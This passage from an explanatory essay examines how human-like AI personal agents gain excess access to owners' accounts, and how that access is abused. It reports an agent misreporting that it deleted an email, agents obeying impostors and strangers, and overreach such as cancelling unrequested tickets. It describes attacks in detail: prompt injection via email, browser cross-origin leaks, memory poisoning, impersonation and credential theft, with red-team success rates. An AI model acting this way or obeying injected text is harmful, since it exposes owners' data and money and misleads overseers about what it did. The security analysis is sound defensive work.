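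### A direct test with passwords and permissions

No completed experiment appears to vary an agent's persona and measure the passwords or permissions that people then give it. Schroeder and Schroeder came close, but they measured permissions using boxes on a questionnaire. *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust* (2020) asked people what they would be willing to share with an imagined financial chatbot, called either Emma or XRO23.

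In *When Anthropomorphic Realism Backfires*, Kim, D'Arcy and Straub (2026) preregistered an experiment on IT support requests that mainly measures whether people disclose their credentials. They plan to vary how quickly the agent responds and how much authority and urgency its request conveys. The experiment will show how people react to a request that may be fraudulent, which differs from setting up their own assistant.

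*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could serve as a template for the missing experiment. Its participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions, and only the handling of permissions varied. To test whether human-like design makes people hand over more, researchers could keep the handling of permissions the same and vary the assistant's persona.

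Half of the participants would set up an agent with a name, a furry avatar and warm first-person messages. The other half would set up the same agent with a product label and neutral messages. Both versions would do the same tasks equally well and request the same access for the same stated reasons. Only some requests would be necessary for the task. For instance, an agent that claims a refund needs to read the receipt but not the rest of the mailbox. The main measure would be the number of unnecessary permissions people grant. The researchers would also record how often people type in a password when a more limited connection is available.

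Participants' choices would need real consequences. Researchers can't reasonably collect strangers' bank passwords, but they could give each participant an account with some money in it, which the participant keeps unless the agent loses it. The trial should also run for several weeks, because an agent's memory of its owner takes time to have an effect. Another group could set up the plain agent after seeing a verified record of its good work. If that group granted more access and the furry agent's owners didn't, trust would affect how much access people grant, but the furry character would not be the source of that trust.

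Such a trial is feasible, though it might have to be large. If the persona had as large an effect as talking instead of typing did in the street-corner study, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If the effect were only as large as the one on trust in competence that Reani and colleagues' figures imply, they would need nearly 800 in each group.

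If owners granted the furry agent more unnecessary permissions, that would support the premise. If the extra permissions were all necessary, the character would be making the agent more useful without creating excess access. If the two groups behaved alike, there would be little security reason to remove the character.

### Changing the persona

The evidence for giving agents plainer personas is weak. A humanised survey chatbot drew more disclosure, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design raised trust in some countries. But in other experiments the persona made no difference to trust, and a plainer agent might even lead people to hand over more. People who firmly believe that machines are safe might be more willing to give their card details to something that looks like a machine. A company could make its agent plainer at little cost, but it should start with the writing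 style rather than the name. Reani and colleagues' results suggest that changing "David" to a serial number would achieve nothing, while a less chatty style might help a little.

Reminders that the agent is software may have little effect, as Nass's theory implies. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to an AI, but in a preliminary study of 1,100 people in ten countries, 68% still found the chatbot at least somewhat human-like and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. A reminder could even increase trust. Sundar suggested that developers who want more trust should make clear that a system is a machine with no human involved. Similarly, Kim and colleagues predict that people will disclose credentials most when they are sure what the agent is but can't easily tell whether its request is legitimate.

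Reminders may still help. The participant who told the reciprocal chatbot that it was just an AI was giving that as a reason to refuse. Several of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed mistakenly thought the law protected what they said to chatbots. A notice that corrects a specific mistake like this seems more promising than a general reminder that the chatbot is a machine. When an agent asks for access to an inbox, for example, the notice could state which company will be able to read the mail and for how long. Nine of the interviewees wanted chatbots to detect sensitive conversations and offer privacy prompts or temporary chats, though people often ask for warnings that they later ignore.

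The best-supported of these remedies is to keep emotional appeals out of requests for access. An agent could still be friendly when it reports on a dinner booking. When it needed a password or a new permission, it would state in neutral words what access it needed, for which task and why, without sympathy, flattery or promises of discretion. Zhan and colleagues' experiment supports this most directly, because the sympathetic chatbot's requests for data raised less suspicion than the same kind of request without sympathy. Schroeder and Schroeder's result suggests also putting the request in writing, even if the owner is on the phone.

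The same experiment is also the main evidence against the remedy, because the direct and user-benefits chatbots collected more data than the sympathetic one. Neutral wording therefore doesn't guarantee that people will give less. A rule about requests also leaves in place whatever rapport the agent has built over the preceding weeks. But people who were uneasy about those chatbots could protect themselves by inventing a name or an age. An agent can't log in with an invented password, so an uneasy owner has to refuse the request or find a way to connect the account with more limited access.

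## Excess access: when an agent can reach more than its task needs

An owner needs to know how much access a task requires in order to limit the agent's access sensibly. The argument's second premise, that trust produces excess access, also depends on what the task requires, because access is excessive only when it exceeds that amount.

### Reach and excess as sets

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change with the access it holds, including accounts it can open through other accounts. Each action it can take on each thing counts separately, so reading the flight confirmation is one item and sending mail from the owner's address is another. Excess access is any part of this reach that the current task doesn't need.

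An owner usually finds out quickly if an agent has too little access, because the agent stops and asks for what is missing. Excess access doesn't interrupt the task, so the owner has no reason to look at the settings again.

The access an agent needs, N, depends on the task and changes over time. Once the agent has finished, N is empty and any access it still holds is excess. A standing task makes N much larger. For example, an agent asked to tell its owner about any important email that has gone unanswered needs to read every new message. It doesn't need to send mail or open the owner's bank account, so that access would still be excess.

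R is often larger than the set of things the owner chose to grant, mainly because of the inbox. Most websites email a reset link to people who forget their password, and many also email login codes. R can be found by starting with what the owner granted, adding every account that those things can open, and repeating until there are none left to add. An account that requires two credentials is added only when both are already in the set.

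Security researchers use Account Access Graphs to map which credentials and accounts open which others. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) applied them to people's Apple and Google accounts and found that several participants depended entirely on their phones to get in. The study's concern was that people would lock themselves out, but the same graphs show what someone else could reach with the phone or the inbox. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, describe the registered email account as a single point of failure for a person's other accounts. An earlier paper by Li, Wang and Sun expresses the same idea in its title, *Email as a Master Key*.

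A well-behaved agent will not use most of the access it has. That access still matters because it determines how much can go wrong if the agent makes a mistake or an outsider gains influence over it.

### An example: renting a car

Suppose an owner asks an agent to rent a car for a three-day trip. The owner connects their whole inbox so the agent can find the flight details, gives it a saved card, and lets it use a browser that is signed in to six websites, including the rental company's. The figures below are invented.

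| | What the task needs | What the owner granted |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read one flight confirmation | Read 20,000 old messages and all new ones, and send mail |
| Payment | One payment of about $300 to the rental company | Payments to anyone, up to the card's $5,000 limit |
| Browser | One account, at the rental company | Six signed-in accounts |
| Duration | Until the booking goes through | Until the owner removes the access |

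The passwords for twelve of the owner's accounts can be reset through that inbox. Four of those accounts are already open in the browser, so the inbox gives the agent access to eight more. The agent can therefore reach 15 accounts, counting the inbox itself and the six that are signed in. The task needs only the rental account and one message from the inbox, so the other 13 accounts are entirely excess. The owner directly granted access to seven of the 15, and a consent screen for the mail connection wouldn't have listed the eight that came with the inbox.

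The total depends on how the owner has set up each account. If one of the eight is an old email address that can reset three more accounts, the agent can reach 18. If instead five of the eight also require a code from an app on the owner's phone, the agent can open only three of them, and the total falls to ten. Codes sent by email don't help because the agent can read them. Many websites also have weak recovery procedures that let someone with access to the inbox get around the second factor.

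A count like this gives a pizza shop the same weight as a bank, so it can't measure the likely harm. But it does show which permission exposes the most accounts. If the owner had forwarded the flight confirmation instead of connecting the inbox, the agent could have reached six accounts instead of 15, unless the browser was also signed in to the owner's webmail.

### How often people grant too much

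Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured excess access to data directly in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 Americans, recruited online, to train an imagined personal assistant, and kept 203 of the responses. Each person made permission decisions for 20 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, from areas including travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. The researchers had worked out beforehand which data each request needed, and in five of the 20 requests they added data that it didn't need.

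Almost all participants (97%) shared some data the assistant didn't need. Nobody made the right choice about what to share every time, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90% of the data. Participants also withheld data the assistant needed, but much less often than they shared too much.

Participants had also picked out the data they thought some requests required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Misjudging what the task needed therefore explains much of the over-sharing, but not all of it.

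The study's design probably encouraged caution, because the researchers first asked people about their privacy concerns and every permission question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. But participants were deciding about an imagined assistant and risked none of their own data, which may have led them to grant more access than they would in real life.

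Their answers also varied with the kind of data. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. They shared the name of a workplace chat group in 89% of cases where it wasn't needed, perhaps because it seemed harmless, yet withheld passport information more than half the time. They disagreed most about account credentials, where their answers split almost evenly between sharing and refusing (the standard deviation was 0.498, and an exactly even split would give 0.5).

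This is strong evidence against using the same default for all people and all kinds of data. Sharing music history by default would suit almost all of these participants, but either default for passwords would go against the wishes of about half of them. Refusing access to passwords by default is safer, because an owner soon notices when an agent can't log in and can then grant access, but may never notice that an agent has a password it doesn't need.

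A company could instead try to predict what each owner wants. Wu and colleagues built a model that learned from a person's past choices and from those of similar people. It correctly predicted 85% of "always" and "never" decisions. Its most confident predictions were right 94% of the time, but they covered only about a quarter of the decisions. Without any past choices to learn from, its accuracy fell to 67%. Guessing "share" every time would have been right 69% of the time, but it would have released everything people wanted to keep private.

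Profiles of owners don't solve this problem. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models information about people from five privacy studies, including this one. The information covered their experience with technology, their stated attitudes to privacy and, in some of the studies, their demographics. The best model correctly predicted only 40% of their answers. Even a model that perfectly predicted an owner's choices would copy any habit of granting too much access.

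### Causes other than human-like design

Wu and colleagues gave everyone the same assistant, so its persona can't explain why people guarded their passports more than their chat groups. The persona could have affected how much people shared overall, as could several other factors.

One reason agents get more access than they need is that companies often bundle permissions. According to Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), an owner who links a Google Workspace account gives the company access to Calendar, Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. Someone who only wants help with appointments may also give it access to years of documents, even if they don't trust the agent much.

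Default and standing permissions can have a similar effect, especially when owners misunderstand them. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, used Muse to sell a keyboard. Robb had given Muse "always allow" permissions for a Facebook Marketplace profile that contained his pickup address. He thought Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, but it did both without asking. Apple announced new Mac controls in October, citing a related concern that agents could get broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

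Human-like design may still have contributed to Robb's mistake. He may have expected Muse to check with him first, as a human assistant would. In that case, the persona would have affected what he thought the permission meant, even if it didn't make him trust Muse more.

Agents' tasks are also hard to predict. Wu and colleagues explain that a conventional phone app can list the data it needs when someone installs it, but an agent often finds out what it needs while it is working. If it asked each time, the interruptions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. To avoid them, an owner has to grant in advance whatever access the agent might need, and much of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

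Some owners mainly want to save time. Bhatia was busy planning a wedding and wasn't getting around to important emails. Connecting Gmail to Instinct let Bhatia deal with them through WhatsApp. Bhatia also found Instinct so human-like that it was sometimes easy to forget it was an AI, but gave its usefulness as the reason for connecting the inbox.

Broad access can also be useful. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, argues that a personal agent is "essentially useless" if people won't trust it with sensitive data. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes how Muse found an important message that Ulanoff had missed. This help, like the calendar entries that Wang's agent made, depends on broad access, so the job requires some access that looks excessive for a single errand.

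### Separating the causes

The trial proposed earlier, with a furry agent and a plain one, would test only the persona. Researchers could also vary how people grant access, by giving half of each group a single button that connects everything and having the other half approve each service separately. If separate approval eliminated most of the unnecessary permissions with both agents, the single button would be their main cause. If owners of the furry agent granted more access than owners of the plain one under both methods, the persona would have an effect of its own.

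Similar changes would test the other explanations. Researchers could reverse the default setting, make the narrow option as quick to choose as the broad one, or have the agent list what it needs before it starts. They could also ask owners a few days later what they had allowed. Owners who were surprised by what they had allowed and then removed permissions had probably misunderstood them. To test whether broad access is useful, a company could check its records for permissions that an agent hadn't used in a month. Some of these might still be useful as a precaution, but a large number would suggest that owners were granting more access than they benefited from.

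A friendly, human-like character might also persuade more people to use an agent. Robb, for example, decided to try Muse after seeing its plush avatar on Instagram. Even this trial could miss that effect, because the researchers would assign people their agents. If more people use agents, agents can reach more inboxes and cards, even if each owner grants the same access they would have given a plainer product.

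### Owners who cut back and owners who didn't

After a buyer turned up at his home late at night, Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He told Grantham-Philips that he expected such agents to improve and would consider reconnecting Muse. He has since been testing another agent, Grok Bot.

After Instinct sent an email before getting final approval, Bhatia told it always to ask for permission first. That instruction may change how Instinct behaves, but the Gmail connection still allows it to send mail, so the protection depends on Instinct following the instruction. Removing its permission to send mail would prevent unapproved emails even if Instinct ignored the instruction.

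Ulanoff was more enthusiastic. He named his agent Charlie, called it a new friend and let it read his inbox, draft a reply with him and send it. He described sharing his data as "a fairly significant leap of faith" and felt some trepidation, but concluded that personal agents would probably change the world. His account fits the premise that human-like design encourages people to give agents access, but it fits the usefulness explanation equally well, because he most praised how Muse looked for ways to help.

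All three review or write about technology, and trying new products is part of their work. They may also be freer with access than most people, since participants in Wu and colleagues' study who knew and used AI more tended to share more. Still, Robb and Bhatia became stricter only after their agents had made mistakes. Participants in the study were also stricter when requests included unneeded data. The proportion who made no use of the "never share" option fell from 32% to 21%.

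### The company's access to the data

Giving an agent access may also give access to the company that makes it. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which also stores the owner's data and credentials. By default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models, as Fried and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* point out. Owners can turn this off, and Meta promises not to share conversations or the machine's data with its advertising systems. Zuckerberg expects Muse to make money by taking a small fee from transactions, so Meta has a reason to want access to people's shopping even without advertisements.

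At launch, Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the owner holds, so that even Meta couldn't read the contents. Owners of the ordinary version have to rely more on Meta following its own rules. Encryption would not reduce the number of accounts the agent can reach.

Instinct's policy also allows training by default and lets owners opt out. After an owner opts out, the company can keep using models it has already trained on their information, and it can still train on material flagged for a safety review. The policy excludes information received directly from Google Workspace from all training, but an email that an owner pastes into a chat with Instinct appears to fall under the general rule.

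Disconnecting an account doesn't necessarily remove the data an agent has already collected. The AI Incident Database records a complaint from Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, who disconnected Instinct from a Google account. Three hours later, the agent summarised some of Vo's emails. The connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of older messages to search later. According to Bhatia, owners have to ask separately for this data to be deleted. Similarly, an owner can stop a Dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what the Dot has already received.

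Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. If an owner grants broad access for an afternoon and then removes it, that limits what the agent can do from then on, but the company may keep a copy of everything the agent had already read.

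Human-like design could also affect how people judge this risk. EPIC, an American privacy group, warns in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. People who think of Muse as their own assistant may give little thought to the company that runs it. The owner's friends and relatives have even less say over what the agent reads. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, notes that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what other people wrote to them, even if those people never agreed to it.

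## How outsiders can turn an agent's access against its owner

An outsider can exploit a person's accounts without stealing a password by influencing an agent that already has access to them. The argument's third premise, that excess access can be turned to harm, rests partly on such attacks and partly on overreach, in which an agent that nobody has attacked does something its owner never authorised.

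### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by many customers. The company running the computer let the compiler write to a protected directory to record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

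A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority for them. Hardy's compiler worked as its programmers intended. It served both the company and the customer, but its requests to open files didn't show whose authority it was using.

An agent is a deputy in the same sense, and prompt injection can confuse it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, one of the company's Claude language models, gives the example of an email with hidden text. When the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads that email along with the rest. If the attack works, the agent forwards private messages to the attacker as if the owner had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the owner and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

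The compiler kept file names separate from commands, but a language model receives everything in one stream of text and has to work out from wording and context which parts to follow. Companies train their models to favour the owner's instructions, and some also scan incoming text for anything that looks like an injection. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create the firm boundary that a well-built database program has because it receives commands and data through separate channels. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that protection in the model will never be completely effective.

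The service that receives the request may not detect anything wrong either. According to Anthropic, when an injection leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that holds no private data has nothing to leak, even if it reads hostile web pages. If it reads only what its owner wrote, no outsider can give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, injected instructions may still mislead it, but the data stays where it is.

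Access to an inbox can be enough for an outsider to steal data through an agent. The inbox contains private data, anyone who knows the address can add text to it, and an agent with permission to send mail can pass the contents on. Removing that permission helps only if the agent has no other way to send data out, and an agent with a web browser can usually do so by filling in a form.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is difficult even for specialists. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, could connect only to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the owner's folder could get the agent to upload the owner's other files to that service, but into the attacker's account. The filter let the files through because their destination was approved. Anthropic fixed the flaw and concluded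 that approving an address means approving everything people can do there. For a personal agent, the same risk applies to any approved site where people can post, upload files or send messages.

Willison's three conditions explain how data gets stolen, but they don't cover every harm. An agent that can't send private data anywhere might still follow an attacker's instruction to delete a folder or buy something.

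### Web pages, messages and connectors

Since 1995, web browsers have enforced a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's information, even when one is embedded in the other. This is why people can look at a dubious site in one tab while signed in to their bank in another. An agent that can read both pages can carry information between them. A person could do the same by copying and pasting, but a person is harder to trick into doing it.

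A team at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and presented the results in April 2026. In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet), the researchers found ways for a malicious site to get around the policy that keeps websites from reading each other's data. They carried out an attack on Atlas in which one website took information from another on the same page. In the other three, they found the conditions for similar attacks but did not demonstrate them. The study did not measure how often such attacks would work.

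The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, but the least risky one, Firefox AI Mode, could also do the least. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior authors, said people shouldn't yet trust these agents with a browser that holds their email or bank logins. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the team's report. The other senior author, Franziska Roesner, described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but said making such browsers safe was still an open question.

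Using connectors instead of a browser doesn't remove the problem, because trusted services contain text that strangers wrote. Anthropic warns that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data", citing a connector to a code-sharing site that passes every malware check and then loads a document containing an injection. Calendar invitations and shared documents could expose a personal agent to the same risk.

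### False identities and social pressure

Some attackers can simply talk to the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, lasting memory and broad control over their own virtual machines, and connected them to Discord, a group-chat service. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail.

The agents carried out many requests from people who weren't their owners. One researcher used blame and urgency to get a list of 124 emails from one agent, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it handed it over with the number, a bank account number and medical details still in it. The researchers had made up these details for the test.

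One agent also mistook an impostor for its owner. A researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In an existing channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of that exchange, it accepted the name. It then followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative control. The researchers suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would work on Discord, but an agent that also reads email and other messages needs a reliable way to identify its owner on each service.

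A third failure began with a real mistake by an agent, which had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and dismissed each remedy as inadequate, and the agent kept offering more until it had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. The episode ended when the owner told the agent it could stay. Shapira and colleagues blame training that rewards models for being helpful and for responding to distress. This responsiveness probably makes an agent more pleasant to use, but here it gave a stranger influence over the agent.

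The agents resisted other attacks. One recognized instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image as attacks, and refused more than 14 variations on a fake administrator's command. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one found the gap between channels. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures were possible, and didn't estimate how common they are. They also gave the agents unusually few restrictions, and one of the two models they used, Claude Opus 4.6, has had several successors.

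### Add-ons, stored credentials and exposed installations

A malicious add-on can influence an agent for as long as it stays installed. Skills like OpenClaw's can consist largely of written instructions, so a harmful one doesn't need harmful code. Shapira and colleagues cite research by Schmotz and others, who found that simple injections in skill files could make agents send out private data. An add-on that was safe when the owner installed it may become harmful later. Anthropic points out that an owner can inspect a tool on their own computer and keep the same version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time.

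An attacker who gains influence over an agent may also find credentials within its reach. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw with several language models for Okta, a company that sells identity and login products. They found that when OpenClaw can't connect to a service with an access token, it can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read. Only the model's training then keeps the agent from revealing those secrets in response to a persuasive message. In one test, an agent revealed the credential it used to renew its access to a test Gmail account, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and that the credential should be replaced.

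Kirk and Daly's most striking result involved no attacker. They told an agent to fill in an enquiry form for an imaginary pie business, and it entered all the credentials it had, including passwords, in the email address field. This agent used a small model whose makers had removed the usual safety restrictions, so the test is weak evidence about Muse or Dots. Kirk and Daly report individual demonstrations, not success rates, and some of the agents they tested refused risky requests.

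Attackers may be able to reach an agent's controls directly. The early OpenClaw flaw that Dash described allowed this because outside connections could look as if they came from the owner's machine. Anthropic made a related mistake in Claude Code, its programming agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run commands before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic advises other developers to treat local files and connections with as much suspicion as requests from the internet.

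When people run an agent through a messaging app, whoever controls the messaging account can give the agent instructions. Kirk and Daly tested what an attacker could do after taking over the Telegram account of an owner whose agent had full access to the owner's computer. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, at first kept a login token out of the chat for security reasons, but they still got it to send them the token. It had no obvious way to detect that someone other than its owner was writing. The messaging account therefore needs at least as much protection as the most valuable account the agent can reach.

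### Attacks that stay in memory

An attack can survive in an agent's memory after the original page or message has gone. The University of Washington team explains that an agent may ignore a hostile instruction on a web page but still save it in its notes. When the agent later shortens and reorganises those notes, it may lose the record of where the instruction came from. A safeguard that would have blocked the instruction on the page may then fail to stop it. Some of the browsers the team studied mixed information from different websites in this way.

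Shapira and colleagues showed how an outside document can give an attacker lasting influence over an agent. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added harmful ones. The agent then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to.

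In these tests, the attacker's rules stayed in the agent's memory, but the agent lost its suspicion of the impostor as soon as the conversation moved to a new channel. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, because an injection in any of it loads again each time the agent starts. To undo an attack, the owner therefore has to delete the hostile email and also check the agent's notes, scheduled jobs and linked documents, which many owners won't know exist.

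### When a hijacked agent asks its owner for help

A hijacked agent can ask its owner for what the attacker can't get through the agent alone, such as a bank code from the owner's phone or approval for a payment. Many people would recognise a scam if a stranger emailed to ask for a bank code. They may not suspect their own agent, which would ask in the thread where it usually reports on deliveries and dinner bookings, and could mention a real trip or a friend's name from its memory.

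OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. The login company Auth0 summarises this category as the use of agents' human-like qualities and persuasiveness to manipulate people into unsafe actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* puts more weight on people's excessive trust in agents. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, this category is the only one of the ten in which the target is the user's judgement about what to approve. Its inclusion shows that security specialists take the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence that such attacks are common.

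Genuine requests for passwords make false ones harder to recognise. When Kirk and Daly asked an OpenClaw agent to set up a scheduled job on the social network X, the agent, which nobody had hijacked, asked them to type their login into the Telegram chat. An owner who has answered such a request before has little reason to question the next one. OpenAI's separate login form could help, because an owner who always enters passwords there has reason to be suspicious if a Dot asks for one in conversation.

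It isn't clear how much an agent's persona adds to the danger. A plain agent with a product label could make the same request in the same thread, at an equally convincing moment. The best evidence that a warm manner would help the attacker is Zhan and colleagues' finding that people were less suspicious of requests from a sympathetic chatbot. But that chatbot mostly obtained details such as ages and hobbies, and people may be more careful with a bank code.

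A hijacked agent can also mislead its owner about what they are approving. If the language model writes the description on the approval screen, an injection can influence the description as well as the action. The owner cannot rely on the agent's later account of what it did either. An agent studied by Shapira and colleagues reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but it had only wiped its own mail setup, and its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

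Owners can pass an attack on to their agents too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work instructions from a colleague but included a request to send cloud-service credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them. The model's defences are designed to catch outside text that conflicts with what the user wants, but these instructions came from the user. The employee had trusted a message that seemed to come from a colleague, so a less human-like agent would have been no safer.

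### How often attacks succeed

Early agents looked easy to fool in tests. In August 2025 the security company Guardio reported that Perplexity's Comet browser had bought a watch from a fake Walmart site. In another test, Comet followed a link in a phishing email to a fake bank page and encouraged the user to log in. Models have changed too much since then for these results to show the current risk.

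The system card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports tests by the company Gray Swan, which tried 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios that involved programming, using tools and operating a computer's screen. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on many different models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

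Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in this test when operating a computer's screen, where attacks had a 4.1% success rate after 15 attempts. This matters for personal agents because many of them work through a browser as a person would. Muse and Dots use other companies' models and have their own safeguards, so their rates may be very different.

A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker or human specialists developed against earlier Claude models. In the results for Fable 5.1 below, the added safeguards include software that checks incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, a filter that can block dangerous actions.

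| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Same, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Programming | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The two programming tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but longer training made the automated attacker about six times as successful. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real life, because the attacker could practise on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk detection each time they try.

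Many of the successful attacks worked on an older model rather than on Fable 5.1 itself. When a safety filter judges that a request may involve hacking or biology, it passes the request to an older model. In the stronger programming test, all the successful attacks came through the older model, and in the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attempts involved a fallback to an older model. Owners could therefore have less protection than they would expect from the newest model.

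The browser result with safeguards is encouraging, but a test of 110 scenarios in which no attack succeeded doesn't rule out risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, and 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, the test would still have a 5% chance of finding none. The attacks were also developed against an older model, and attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might work better. Anthropic has since upgraded the model to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

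### From one attempt to a thousand

Even an attack with a 0.1% success rate is a risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, that is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts, the rate was 5–6%, well below the 9.5% calculated above for independent attempts. The attacker could adapt after each failure, which should have made success more likely. The rate was probably lower because attempts on the same target aren't independent. If a model detects an attack in a particular situation, it will probably detect similar attacks there too.

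The system card's results for Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, show this more clearly. In the computer-screen test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 2.5% of all attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent 2.5% chance of success, each scenario would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and the attacker should have succeeded in all or nearly all of them. It succeeded in only six, so Fable 5 was vulnerable in some situations and highly resistant in others.

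In an extreme case, one situation in 1,000 might always be vulnerable and the rest never. An attempt on a randomly chosen situation would then succeed 0.1% of the time, but repeating it 1,000 times in the same situation wouldn't improve the attacker's chances. In practice, attackers also improve their chances by learning and changing their approach, while companies reduce them by detecting attacks and fixing flaws. The 63% figure therefore shows how small risks can add up, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular owner.

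An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are can send one message to a million agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would hijack 1,000 of them on average. Many agents share the same flaws, which doesn't change the average but makes the number vary more, so a message may fail against almost all of them or hijack a large share. Ordinary spam would probably succeed less than 0.1% of the time, since Gray Swan's tests used attacks that had already proved effective.

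Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage one failure could do has grown with agents' abilities and access. An owner can't make the model harder to fool, but can limit how many accounts someone could reach by fooling it, as the car rental example showed.

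## When the agent does what its owner did not ask

Overreach is an action the owner did not authorise, taken by an agent that no attacker has influenced. An owner authorises an action by asking for it, or by asking for something that a reasonable person would take to include it. Permission in the agent's settings is not enough. If it were, working software could hardly ever overreach, because an action that the settings forbid would normally fail.

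### Telling overreach from other failures

Suppose again that an owner asks an agent to rent a car for a three-day trip. The agent books the car, then finds a train ticket for the same trip in the owner's inbox and cancels it as unnecessary. Nobody asked it to cancel the ticket and no attacker was involved, so this is overreach.

If the agent had cancelled the ticket because of instructions hidden on the rental company's page, it would have been hijacked. The owner loses the ticket either way and may not be able to tell which happened. The difference matters for prevention because software that scans web pages for hidden instructions can't stop an agent that cancels tickets on its own initiative.

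To tell a mistake from overreach, it helps to ask whether the owner would still object if the agent had done the same job flawlessly. An agent that books a car for the wrong weekend has made a mistake, because the owner would have accepted a booking for the right one. Cancelling the owner's train ticket is overreach if the owner never wanted it cancelled, however competently the agent does it.

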